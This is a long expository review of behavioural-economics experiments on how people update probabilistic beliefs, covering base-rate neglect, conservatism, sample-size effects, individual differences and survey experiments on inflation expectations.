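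Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, collected 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers that used two symmetrical hypotheses and two possible signals (pieces of evidence, such as one ball). Underinference was far more common than overinference, and it was more severe with larger samples and more informative signals.

Some of this underinference could reflect a reluctance to give extreme answers. A large sample often justifies a probability above 99%, and someone who never goes above 90% will seem to underinfer more as the evidence accumulates. But this reluctance cannot explain the median answer of 60% for 10 heads in 17 spins, because the correct answer, 77%, is not extreme.

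### A model of non-belief in the law of large numbers

According to the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long series of coin flips will almost certainly be very close to the coin's true rate. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2013) starts from evidence that people don't expect this. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how the results of flipping a fair coin would be distributed. Whether the coin was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times, the median participant put the chance of 45% to 55% heads at about 1 in 5, and the chance of 75% to 85% heads at about 1 in 20. These answers are close to correct for 10 flips, where the true chances are 1 in 4 and 1 in 25. But with 1,000 flips, the share of heads is almost certain to be between 45% and 55%.

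In the model, a person knows that a coin lands heads at a rate θ but acts as if each sample of flips had its own rate, drawn at random. Benjamin and colleagues call this the subjective rate. It equals θ on average, and in the main numerical version it follows a Beta(θψ, (1−θ)ψ) distribution. With a smaller ψ, the person thinks a large sample could stray further from θ. When ψ is 10, the person sees a 24% chance that a very large number of fair flips will contain between 45% and 55% heads, which is close to what Kahneman and Tversky's participants said. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from several kinds of experiment that ψ is between 7 and 15.

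To draw conclusions from a sample, the person applies Bayes' rule to these mistaken expectations. For the bags with 60% and 40% red balls, equal priors and a ψ of 10, the odds on bag A after r red balls and b blue ones simplify to

(r + 4)(r + 5) / [(b + 4)(b + 5)]

One red ball gives 30/20, or 1.5, which is correct. For larger samples the model falls far short of Bayes' rule. The last column below shows how many draws, in the same proportions, would justify the person's answer:

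| Sample | Bayes' rule | Model with ψ = 10 | Equivalent number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 69% | 60% | 5.2 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 99.97% | 68% | 9.2 |
| 600 red, 400 blue | almost 100% | 69% | 9.9 |
| Infinitely many, 60% red | 100% | 69% | 10 |

In this version, no amount of data from the correct bag counts for more than ψ draws. How much harm this does depends on the mix of balls in the bags. If ψ is 10 and the bags contain 80% and 20% red balls, a person who starts with even odds can still become 99.98% sure of the correct bag. With 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2.25, so someone who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong bag will still favour it after an infinite sample.

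A Bayesian who suspected that the rate actually changed from sample to sample would do the same calculation. With a ψ of about 54, several times the laboratory estimate, this calculation treats 158 survey respondents as 41 and 750,000 as 55, close to the median implied sample sizes of 41 and 52 in the chart experiments. Distrust of the survey could also explain those figures, but it is much less likely to explain errors in urn experiments.

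### Overinterpreting small samples

People who expect too much variation in large samples often expect too little in small ones. Tversky and Kahneman called the second error belief in the "law of small numbers", the idea that even a short run of coin flips should resemble the coin's true rate of heads. Matthew Rabin modelled this belief in 2002 by supposing that people treat flips as draws without replacement from a small urn, so that each head makes the next one seem less likely.

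If a person treats flips of Griffin and Tversky's coin as draws without replacement from an urn of 10 balls, 6 of the balls are heads when the coin favours heads and 4 are heads when it favours tails. The chance of three heads in a row is then (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 17%, if the coin favours heads, and (4 × 3 × 2)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 3%, if it favours tails. Three heads therefore seem 5 times as probable with a coin that favours heads, when they are really 3.4 times as probable. The person ends up 83% sure that the coin favours heads, close to the median answer of about 85%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 77%.

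The two beliefs are compatible because they concern samples of different sizes. Suppose people expect sample proportions to vary by roughly the same amount whatever the sample size. If that amount is right for about 10 flips, it is too small for 3 flips and far too large for 1,000. Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless treat the beliefs as separate biases. They leave the law of small numbers out of their main model, so it cannot explain why people infer too much from three heads in a row. They combine the two biases in a more complicated version.

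Neither belief would cause an error when there is only one draw, so errors with single draws must have another cause. A person who imagines an urn of 10 balls gives the first draw its correct probability, and so does a person whose subjective rate equals the true rate on average.

### Weak and strong evidence from a single card

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, looked for such errors with 500 online participants. A computer chose one of two card decks with equal probability and showed one card from it. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. The majority suit's share of a deck ranged from 50.5% to 95.3% across 12 rounds. Because the decks were equally likely to be chosen, this share is also the correct probability that the card came from the deck in which its suit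 is the majority. Earlier experiments with a single draw of this kind had never used a share below 60%.

The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so a participant might learn that 202 of 337 cards were diamonds. Nearly everyone moved their belief in the right direction, but on average they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, the curve that best fits the average perceived strength is

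perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Dividing the perceived strength by S gives the weight on the card, γ. Converting the curve back into percentages shows what the typical answers would be:

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the curve | Weight on the card, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 73% | 70.6% | 0.88 |
| 88% | 81.5% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.68 |

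The curve crosses the Bayesian line when 64% of a deck is one suit. For asymmetrical decks, where the share of diamonds in one deck differs from the share of spades in the other, it crosses at 66%.

The large weights at the top of the table correspond to small errors in percentage points. Someone who says 51% when the correct answer is 50.5% has treated the signal as twice as strong as it is, so rounding could produce some of the overinference. But rounding doesn't explain the results around 55% well, and Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern when the prior was one third, which puts the round numbers in different places. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people weren't simply unwilling to give that answer.

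Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can easily tell which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is. They make a rough estimate and, knowing it is rough, adjust it towards a strength they consider normal. This raises their estimates of weak signals and lowers those of strong ones. Adjusting a noisy estimate in this way is consistent with Bayes' rule for someone who cannot calculate the exact strength, even though the resulting belief can differ from the posterior the experimenter calculates.

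In a follow-up with another 500 people, the researchers varied the strength of the card and set the prior for one deck at a half, a third or a quarter. Participants again overinferred from weak signals and underinferred from strong ones, and controlling for base-rate neglect hardly changed the estimates. The overall weight on the prior was 0.98. In separate analyses, base-rate neglect was significant for strong signals and absent for weak ones.

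In a third experiment, on a more familiar subject and with no stated odds, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. The researchers compared the changes with an independent statistical estimate. A basket in the first quarter usually reveals little about the final result, while one in the fourth reveals much more. The fans reacted too strongly in the first quarter and too weakly in the fourth, with the average error switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third. The statistical estimate is a less certain benchmark than the composition of a deck, but the result makes it unlikely that the pattern comes only from trouble with large, awkward fractions.

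### Where opposite errors cancel

In these experiments, the group's typical answer departs from Bayes' rule in a predictable direction, so averaging does not remove the error. A group can also match Bayes' rule without individual errors cancelling out. A researcher who used only decks with 64% of one suit would find an average weight of almost exactly 1, even though the same people overinfer at 55% and underinfer at 90%.

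Errors also change direction as sample size increases. In Griffin and Tversky's study, the median answers were too high for samples of 3 and 5 spins and too low for 9 and 17, so the median would probably have been about right for six or seven. In the chart experiments, the mean implied sample size rose only from 212 for the small survey to 360 for the large dataset. If it rises steadily in between, it must equal the true sample size somewhere between 212 and 360, not far from the 158 cases for which the pooled answers looked Bayesian.

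The two crossing points are partly independent. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people reacted less to several cards shown at once than to a single card of the same total strength, and that the reduction was about the same for weak and strong evidence. Splitting evidence into more pieces therefore weakens people's reactions at every strength and changes the strength at which they match Bayes' rule. A group tested with one sample size and one pair of bags may match Bayes' rule only because it is near a crossing point, so researchers need to test several of each to tell whether people update correctly in general.

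People's errors can also depend on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) found that participants given the same information underreacted when they judged which underlying state had produced the signals, but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. The researchers attribute most of the gap to participants using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks.

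More general theories try to predict when each error will occur. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) combines limited attention with imprecise processing, and predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that the strength of a signal usually depends on several features, and that people adjust too little for those they neglect. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting several can make them too sensitive to a remaining feature, so that they overreact to weak and strong signals alike. If this is right, some tasks may have no point at which overreaction turns into underreaction.

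### Four cards, one at a time

Most of these experiments ask for one answer per sample. When evidence arrives in stages, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a person updates after each piece or uses all the evidence at once. In the model of non-belief in the law of large numbers, the two methods can give different posteriors. Someone who updated separately after each of 100 balls would follow Bayes' rule, because the model agrees with it for samples of one, but someone who treated 60 red and 40 blue balls as a single sample would reach only 68%. Benjamin and colleagues point out that any such model needs an assumption about how people group the evidence. Differences in grouping might also explain why Phillips and Edwards, who showed chips one by one, did not find that underinference grew with the number of chips.

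Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested how 240 online participants updated their beliefs in stages. The main analysis excluded those who made basic mistakes in at least half of their decisions. Participants saw four cards from one of two decks and, after each card, estimated how likely it was that the cards came from a given deck. The cards stayed on the screen, but participants' earlier answers did not. When the two decks were equally likely and 60% of the cards in each were its majority colour, the mean answers were very close to the correct probabilities. After two blue cards and one orange, the mean answer for the mainly blue deck was 58%, compared with a correct 60%. After three blue and one orange, it was 68.7%, compared with 69%.

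These means combine different orders of the same cards. When the orange card came last, the average was about 9 percentage points lower after three cards and 10 points lower after four than when it came earlier. The near-perfect mean of 68.7% must therefore combine answers of around 72% when the last card was blue and around 62% when it was orange. Roughly a quarter to a third of participants caused most of this difference. After an orange card, they often switched to favouring the orange deck even though most of the cards had been blue, but they corrected their answers after one more blue card.

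Sarnoff also tested whether people's updates depend only on their current belief and the new evidence, a property Sarnoff calls "prior sufficiency". Suppose someone says after three cards that the blue deck has a 70% chance, and then sees another blue card. Under Bayes' rule, their new answer should be the same as if the experimenter had told them the chance was 70% and then shown them one blue card. Each participant also updated once from each of several stated priors, and Sarnoff matched these answers to the ones the same person had given during the sequences.

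Participants ended up more confident when they had formed the prior themselves. For sequences with one orange card that ended in a blue one, the gap was 3.8 percentage points after three cards and 6.9 after four. With decks containing 80% of one colour, the gaps were 4.1 and 13.6 points. This is a problem for Grether's regression, in which the next answer depends only on the previous belief and the new signal. Sarnoff found that the regression fitted poorly after the first card, whichever weights she used.

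One likely reason is that people reassess all the cards each time. Two blue cards and one orange justify the same belief as a single blue card, because one blue and one orange cancel out. Yet beliefs were 4 to 10 points higher when more cards had accumulated, even after Sarnoff controlled for differences in the previous belief. The model of non-belief in the law of large numbers predicts the opposite, since the same surplus of blue cards should count for less in a larger sample. Four cards are too few to test the model's predictions for large samples, but the result suggests that the model predicts beliefs poorly in short sequences.

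### Going back to the original evidence

*The Structure of Sequential Updating* shows that people's answers depend on more than their last stated belief. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) asked whether people want to rely on that belief. The 860 participants first judged 20 samples of 1 to 15 balls from bags with 60% and 40% red balls. They then practised updating in two formats, one showing only their own earlier answer and the other showing the original prior and balls. Finally, they chose a format for later questions.

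Among the 427 people who expected to see a new ball, 68% chose to see the original evidence again rather than their own earlier answer. Many of them did not feel strongly about the choice. When offered five cents to switch, only 30% of the 427 still chose the original evidence, and 13% still chose their earlier answer. The other 433 participants knew that no new ball would come, so they could have repeated their first answer. Even so, 60% chose to see the evidence again, but those who would not switch for five cents were no more likely to choose the evidence than their earlier answer.

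When Kang and colleagues also offered the correct Bayesian posterior, calculated by a computer, 76% of those in the new-ball group who had wanted the original evidence chose to start from that posterior instead, so they did not object to summaries as such. Kang and colleagues conclude that people distrust their own answers. In support of this, 72% wanted the original evidence for questions they had felt unsure about, compared with 56% for questions they had felt confident about. But among people who refused the five cents, the preference for the original evidence was stronger for the confident answers, which does not fit the explanation.

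Going back to the original balls would not reliably have helped. About half of the participants had been more accurate in practice when they started from their own answer, and about half when they saw the original balls. Participants' relative confidence in the two formats weakly predicted which one they chose, but their relative accuracy did not.

Some experiments use a person's first answer as the prior for the next update. If people treat that answer as a provisional guess and return to the evidence behind it when they update, the Bayesian posterior is calculated from a belief they never intended to use.

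## Repeated measurements of the same person

With only one update per person, researchers cannot tell a slip from a habit. Suppose 100 people each update once, and the weights they give the data, γ, average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This spread might be all noise, all lasting differences between people, or a mixture, for example if the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the random errors one of 0.4. (The squares, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to 0.25, the square of 0.5.) Further answers from the same people tell the three cases apart:

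| | Only noise | Only lasting differences | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of weights, one answer each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between two answers by the same people | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Spread of personal averages over 25 answers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, here 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Averaging 25 answers cuts the random errors to a fifth of their size but leaves the lasting differences unchanged. This averaging works best when the questions are separate. In the linked-prediction experiment, each answer helped determine the next question, so errors could carry over from one answer to the next.

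### Ten thousand rings

A computer task about a box of green and red rings has produced a very large set of repeated answers. Participants click to draw a ring and set a slider to the probability of drawing a green one. Occasionally, without warning, the computer replaces the box with a new one, whose share of green rings is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Earlier studies found that the median estimate of all participants closely followed the true share. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, asked whether this also holds for each person.

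Eleven participants each completed ten sessions of 1,000 draws and earned money for accuracy. *Forecasting the outcome of a time-varying Bernoulli process*, the researchers' earlier description of the data, reports that the participants were students at Columbia University and that a session took about 27 minutes.

The benchmark is a Bayesian who sees the same rings and knows how often boxes change. Khaw and colleagues give the chance of a new box after each draw as 0.5% when they describe this benchmark, but as 0.05, or 5%, when they describe the task. The 0.5% figure is more plausible, because the benchmark follows the true share closely, which it could not do if the box changed every 20 draws or so.

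To describe each person's bias, the researchers compared the reported probability, R, with the Bayesian one, B:

ln[R/(1 − R)] = α + β × ln[B/(1 − B)] + random error

An unbiased person has an α of 0 and a β of 1. A β below 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, and a β above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. A positive α raises every estimate of the share of green rings. The random error has a standard deviation of σ. Participants moved the slider after only 8.8% of draws, so Khaw and colleagues based their main estimates on those moments. Otherwise, they might have mistaken participants' reluctance to move the slider for unwillingness to change their minds.

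The table shows six of the 11 participants. The percentages follow from each person's α and β.

| Participant | β | α | σ | Typical report when Bayes' rule gives 20% | Typical report when Bayes' rule gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 1.21 | 33% | 61% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 34% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 23% | 79% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 20% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.46 | −0.06 | 0.93 | 11% | 88% |
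| 8 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.17 | 9% | 94% |
| Average parameters of all 11 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 21% | 82% |

Five participants' estimates were reliably too close to 50%, five participants' were reliably too extreme, and only one participant had a β statistically indistinguishable from 1. The near-perfect group result therefore came from opposite biases that cancelled out. The α values were less balanced, since eight participants reliably overestimated the share of green rings and only one reliably underestimated it. But the average α is small, and would turn a correct 50% into 52%.

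A model with a separate α, β and σ for each person predicted the estimates better than any model with shared values, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Khaw and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. In one, people move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. In another, they report the share of green among the last few rings but misremember some of the colours. Someone who gets one colour in ten wrong will on average report a share of 80% as 74%. The formula above fitted all 11 participants better than the fixed-fraction rule, and nine better than the memory rule. It describes the shape of each person's bias but not its cause. One possible cause is that people give each new ring the wrong weight. A model of that error fitted about half of the participants almost as well.

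### Noise and stability in the ring task

The participants' reports were also very noisy. When Bayes' rule gives 80%, about a third of the reports from an unbiased person with the average σ of 0.83 would fall below 64% or above 90%. σ is 1.039 in a model that treats everyone as unbiased, and giving each person their own β lowers it to 0.912. Individual values of β therefore account for about 23% of the variance (σ²) around the Bayesian forecast. Including the draws after which people left the slider alone does not change this share. The other 77% includes true randomness, changes from one session to the next, and any bias that the formula does not capture.

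The sampling hypothesis proposes that people draw a few values from the correct posterior. This could produce some of the noise in their estimates, but it would not make one person's estimates consistently too extreme and another's consistently too moderate.

β was fairly stable across sessions. It varied about twice as much between people as within them, although this difference just missed statistical significance. The correlation between people's β in the early and late sessions was 0.59, but with 11 people the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Participant 2, who had the lowest β overall, averaged 0.76 when the researchers fitted each session separately, so part of that extreme result depends on the method. The amount of noise was the most stable characteristic, with a correlation of 0.86. α was not stable at all (−0.29). A person could overestimate green reliably in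 the pooled data without having a lasting tendency to do so.

Khaw and colleagues warn that the biases might not cancel in another sample. The average β across the 11 participants is 1.03, but the 95% confidence interval for the average in the wider population runs from about 0.75 to 1.30. At those limits, the typical report would be 74% and 86%, respectively, when Bayes' rule gives 80%. The 10,000 draws per person provide precise information about these participants, but the sample is still only 11 people.

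### Base-rate neglect and underinference in the same person

*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments designed to measure both errors in the same person. Participants gave whole probability distributions by adjusting 11 bars to show how likely it was that 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the chips in a bag were red. They then saw four red chips and one blue one and adjusted the bars again.

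The researchers assumed that each person starts from a mixture of their stated prior and a flat one:

prior used = w × stated prior + (1 − w) × flat prior

A w of 1 means the person fully uses the stated prior, and a w of 0 means complete base-rate neglect. A person who gives the chips a weight of γ updates as if they had seen 4γ red chips and γ blue ones. Someone who neglects a prior centred on 50% will draw a peak too close to 80%, the share of red in the sample, while someone who underweights the chips will draw one that is too low and too wide.

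In the first experiment, participants stated their own priors and could draw more chips after the first five. In the second, some participants saw a prior that peaked at 80% red and supposedly came from a previous player. The third compared people who stated their own priors with people who received the average prior from the first experiment.

| Condition | People | Ignored the prior (w below 0.1) | Used nearly all of it (w above 0.9) | Underweighted the chips (γ below 1) | Correlation between w and γ |
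|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prior, 5 chips | 107 | 51% | 18% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Own prior, as many chips as wanted | the same 107 | 56% | 22% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Given a prior with a peak at 80% | 121 | 39% | 3% | 39% | 0.14 |
| Own prior, third experiment | 128 | 44% | 23% | 52% | 0.14 |
| Given the average prior | 133 | 26% | 41% | 71% | −0.04 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant. Howe and colleagues had expected people who neglected the prior to give the chips more weight. They conclude that separate mental processes determine how much weight people give to the prior and to the chips.

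This is a strong conclusion to draw from one or two updates per person. Random error weakens correlations, so if only 30% of the variation in each measured weight were lasting, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as about −0.18. The researchers checked that their method could recover the weights from simulated answers, with correlations of at least 0.97. This shows that the fitting works when people draw exactly what the model predicts, but not that the same person would draw a similar distribution the next day. Howe and colleagues also leave open whether people use the same weights across problems.

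A group estimate can also describe hardly anyone in the group. When participants in the third experiment received a prior, their pooled answers implied a w of 0.32, but 41% of them had used nearly all of the prior and 26% almost none. These differences do not cancel out as they did with the rings because, in the model, w cannot exceed 1, so nobody can offset another person's neglect of the prior by giving it too much weight.

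### Does responsiveness to feedback carry over between tasks?

To find out whether a tendency is lasting, researchers need to observe it on separate occasions or in different tasks. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, collected 18 updates from each of 297 students at Aarhus University. The students took three short tests of pattern recognition, anagrams and arithmetic. After each test, they estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half of a group of eight. They then saw six balls from an urn, one at a time, and revised their estimate after each. The urn held seven black balls and three red ones if the student was in the top half, and three black and seven red otherwise.

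Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should move to 70% after one black ball. Even when the analysis excluded tests on which students moved in the wrong direction, they gave the balls a weight of only about 0.40, which would take them from 50% to 58%. About a quarter of all updates were zero, and a tenth went the wrong way.

This underinference does not show in the average belief, which was 54% before the feedback and 55% afterwards, close to the correct average of 50%. Students raised their beliefs too little after good news and lowered them too little after bad news, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

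Buser and colleagues measured each student's "relative conservatism" by comparing their updates with the average update of students who had the same prior and saw the same colour. They also measured whether each student leaned towards good news more than others did. These are the correlations between tests:

| Pair of tests | Relative conservatism | Leaning towards good news |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams and arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.15 |
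| Anagrams and patterns | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Arithmetic and patterns | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Buser and colleagues conclude that relative conservatism is a personal trait but that leaning towards good news is not. They cite a similar result by Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li, who found that individual conservatism was consistent across tasks unrelated to people's abilities.

The correlations are highly significant, but they average only 0.27, which reflects a lot of random error. Only about a quarter of the variation in a score based on six updates carries over to another test. If errors in different updates are independent, that share would be about 6% for a single update and 53% for all 18, and reaching 80% would take more than 60 updates. Some of the remaining variation may come from lasting differences between students that are specific to one kind of test, since students updated more conservatively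 on tests they considered relevant to their field of study.

A modest trait can have large effects when updates accumulate. Among students who saw one good signal and five bad ones, those who were one standard deviation more conservative ended up about 10 percentage points more confident. Together, the two measures raised the share of variation in final beliefs that was explained from 46% to 67%. This increase is partly an artifact, because the researchers calculated the measures from the same updates that produced the final beliefs. Better evidence comes from a later choice between a fixed payment per correct answer and a competition against another student. Relative conservatism helped predict who would compete, even after the researchers controlled for final beliefs.

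### Sorting people by the rule they use

Repeated answers can also show whether people follow different rules from one another. In *Are People Bayesian?*, El-Gamal and Grether (1995) analysed 4,520 choices by 257 students at four institutions in California. Each student made between 14 and 21 choices. Cage A contained four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B contained three of each. The experimenters chose a cage at random, with a known probability of one third, one half or two thirds for cage A. They then drew six balls from it, putting each one back, and the students said which cage they thought the balls came from.

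El-Gamal and Grether considered every rule of the form "choose cage A if at least so many balls are N", with a separate threshold for each prior. They assumed that students sometimes ignore their rule and choose at random, and assigned each student to the rule that matched the most choices. Three rules stood out:

| Rule | N balls needed when the prior for A is 1/3 | When it is 1/2 | When it is 2/3 | Students, two rules allowed | Students, three rules allowed |
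|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5 | 4 | 3 | 162 | 120 |
| Ignoring the prior | 4 | 4 | 4 | 95 | 93 |
| Giving the prior too much weight | 6 | 4 | 2 | none | 44 |

A model with two rules did better than one with three on the study's statistical criterion, so the evidence for a separate group that gives the prior too much weight is weaker. Individual assignments are also uncertain. In simulations, about 15% of simulated people who used Bayes' rule, with occasional random choices, were misclassified.

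Assuming that every student follows Bayes' rule leaves 19% of the choices unexplained. Allowing for a second rule reduces this to 15%, so lasting differences between students account for about a fifth of the deviations. This is close to the 23% in the ring task, although the two calculations measure different things. El-Gamal and Grether point out that their method tends to underestimate randomness, because it assigns each student the rule that best fits their choices.

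People's choices between two cages give only limited evidence of their beliefs. Someone who gives both the prior and the balls half the correct weight will choose the same cage as a Bayesian every time, even though their probabilities are always too close to 50%. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem also makes it hard to separate noise from bias. In its model, the chance of choosing cage A depends on how far the person's belief is from 50%, divided by a measure of noise. A person who correctly believes that A has a 70% chance might choose it 88% of the time. Someone who believes that the chance is only 52%, but has a tenth of the noise, would also choose it 88% of the time. Collecting more choices of this kind will hardly help, so researchers need to ask for probabilities too.

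Mu and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 221 of these students and rejected the idea that everyone followed Bayes' rule with the same amount of noise. But the students would still have picked the right cage about 93% as often as a perfect Bayesian, mainly because many of the choices were easy or so close that either answer was reasonable.

### Who is convinced by a consensus?

The experiments with balls and rings have a clear Bayesian answer, but everyday evidence often consists of what other people say. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 78 American adults 60 claims over two sessions, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after reading four mock social media posts. For a third of the claims, all four posts agreed and cited different sources. For another third, all four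 agreed and cited the same source. For the rest, two posts supported the claim and two opposed it.

All but three participants responded more to a consensus than to divided opinion. The median difference was 23 points, and individual differences ranged from almost none to more than 40 points.

Standard theories hold that four independent sources should be more convincing than one source cited four times. The median participant moved only 2 points further when the sources were independent, but sensitivity to the difference varied between people. Individually, 22% of participants clearly responded more to independent sources and 8% to the repeated source, with a median difference of 9 points in each group. The other 70% showed no clear preference. Alister and colleagues suggest that responding more to the repeated source can be reasonable if people take repeated citations as a sign that a source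 is reliable.

They also tested whether these preferences last. Among the 23 people with a clear preference, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.57. This overstates the consistency, because the researchers had selected these people using data from both sessions. Someone whose results pointed in opposite directions in the two sessions would have shown little overall preference and been left out. Even if the two sessions' results were unrelated, selecting the 30% of people with the largest overall effects would produce a correlation of about 0.45. The correlation for all 78 participants would be a better test.

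### What averaging can remove

Lasting differences between people account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the deviation in individual answers in the ring and cage experiments, and for much less of the deviation in a single update in the feedback experiment. Most of the deviation in any one answer is therefore noise, or at least varies from one occasion or task to another. This supports the claim that errors cancel when many people's answers are averaged, as long as the noise is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it.

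Lasting differences can cancel too, but only if the group contains the right mix of people. In the mixed example at the start, the average weight of 100 people who each answer 25 times has a standard error of 0.031. If 2,500 people each answer once, the number of answers is the same but the standard error is 0.010. More answers from the same 100 people could never bring it below 0.030.

The mix also differs between groups. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed for two rules, they classified 73% of the students at the University of California, Los Angeles as using Bayes' rule, but only 46% of those at Pasadena City College. Buser and colleagues found that women updated more conservatively than men. Sampling more people from the same population would make the average more precise, but their biases would not necessarily cancel out.

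The Aarhus students also differed in how strongly they responded to feedback, but their weights centered on about 0.40, so their average response would still be far too weak no matter how many students were included. The ring task is the clearest case in which lasting biases balanced out across people, and Khaw and colleagues call for a larger study to find out whether they usually do.

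## Survey experiments and professional forecasts

Outside the laboratory, people hold beliefs about inflation, their future earnings or a president's record without being told the probabilities. Economists and political scientists study how people revise such beliefs by running information experiments in surveys. They ask respondents what they expect, give a randomly chosen group a relevant fact, such as an official statistic or an expert forecast, and then ask everyone again. The rest serve as a control group, because some people change their answers simply when asked a second time.

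If beliefs follow bell curves, Bayes' rule puts the new expectation between the old one and the fact:

new expectation = (1 − w) × old expectation + w × fact

w = variance of the prior / (variance of the prior + variance of the fact's error)

People who are less certain of their prior should therefore move further toward the forecast. Suppose two people expect inflation of 5% and read a forecast of 2%, and both think the forecast's error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the first person's prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, w is 0.2 and the new expectation is 4.4%, while a standard deviation of 2 points for the second person gives a w of 0.8 and a new expectation of 2.6%.

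Rearranging the first formula shows that a person's revision equals w times the gap between the fact and their old expectation. Researchers therefore estimate the average weight by fitting a line to revisions against gaps and taking its slope. People whose expectations start far from the fact have the most influence on this slope.

### Inflation expectations

*The Price Is Right* (Armantier, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) analysed the answers of 325 Americans who took an online survey in early 2011. Respondents said what inflation they expected over the next 12 months, then guessed either what professional economists were forecasting or how much food prices had risen in the past year. The researchers told a random 75% of them the correct figure, then asked everyone again what inflation they expected.

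Respondents who learned the professional forecast, 1.96%, had overestimated it by 3.6 percentage points on average. For each point of this gap, they revised their own expectation by 0.39 points. Someone who had thought economists were forecasting 7% would typically lower their own expectation by about 2 points. Learning the figure for food prices had no measurable effect on expectations, although respondents had overestimated it by even more. They may have seen little connection between past food prices and future inflation.

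Less certain respondents reacted more strongly, as Bayes' rule predicts. Armantier and colleagues also asked respondents for a probability distribution and split the sample at the median variance. A 10-point gap moved the less certain half by 5.5 points and the more certain half by 1.0. Bayes' rule would produce this difference if the less certain half's standard deviation were about 3.3 times the other half's, and if both halves trusted the forecast equally and considered it equally relevant. But the researchers did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that they cannot test whether respondents are Bayesian.

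The estimated reaction also depends on how the survey asks about beliefs. When Armantier and colleagues used the means of respondents' probability distributions instead of their single best guesses, the revision per point of gap fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Bayes' rule cannot explain why the same people, after reading the same forecast, would revise their best guesses about four times as much as the means of their distributions.

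Individual answers were noisy too. More than half of the 40 people in the control group for the professional forecast changed their expectation without receiving any information. Their average change, ignoring direction, was 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for those who saw the forecast.

Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2014), in *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices*, compared the United States and Argentina, where people have different reasons to follow inflation. Over the previous five years, inflation had averaged 1.8% a year in the United States and about 22.5% in Argentina. Across the experiments, 10,000 participants stated what they thought inflation had been over the past year. Some then saw statistics or the price histories of supermarket products, and all predicted inflation for the coming year.

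Americans gave the inflation statistics a weight of about 85%, and Argentines about 50%. The difference fits Bayes' rule if people pay more attention to inflation when it is high and so have firmer priors. Distrust of Argentina's discredited official figures is a less likely explanation, because the researchers used private-sector statistics there and the two countries' weights on supermarket prices differed by a similar amount.

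These weights probably overstate how much people learned. Someone who has just read "1.5%" may give an answer near it to please the researcher, or because the number is still in their mind. To test for these effects, Cavallo and colleagues questioned people again months later, checked whether the information also changed expectations about other quantities, such as interest rates, and showed some participants price changes for products they knew were fictitious. They concluded that only about half of the response reflected genuine learning. People who copied the charts in the correlation experiments would have created the same problem.

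### Updating by some people instead of by everyone

An average weight of 40% could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way to the figure they are shown, or that half move 80% of the way and the rest don't move at all. In Armantier and colleagues' study, 42% of respondents shown the professional forecast and 53% of those shown the food price figure kept their original answer. Some had little reason to change it. Among those shown the forecast, people who kept their answer had initially been 2.0 points above it on average, compared with 4.8 points for those who revised. Rounding may also have hidden small updates.

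*State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2025) reports experiments in the United States and Germany using professional inflation forecasts that households perceived as more or less precise. Households reacted more to the forecasts they perceived as more precise, as Bayes' rule predicts. But perceived precision affected only whether people updated, not by how much.

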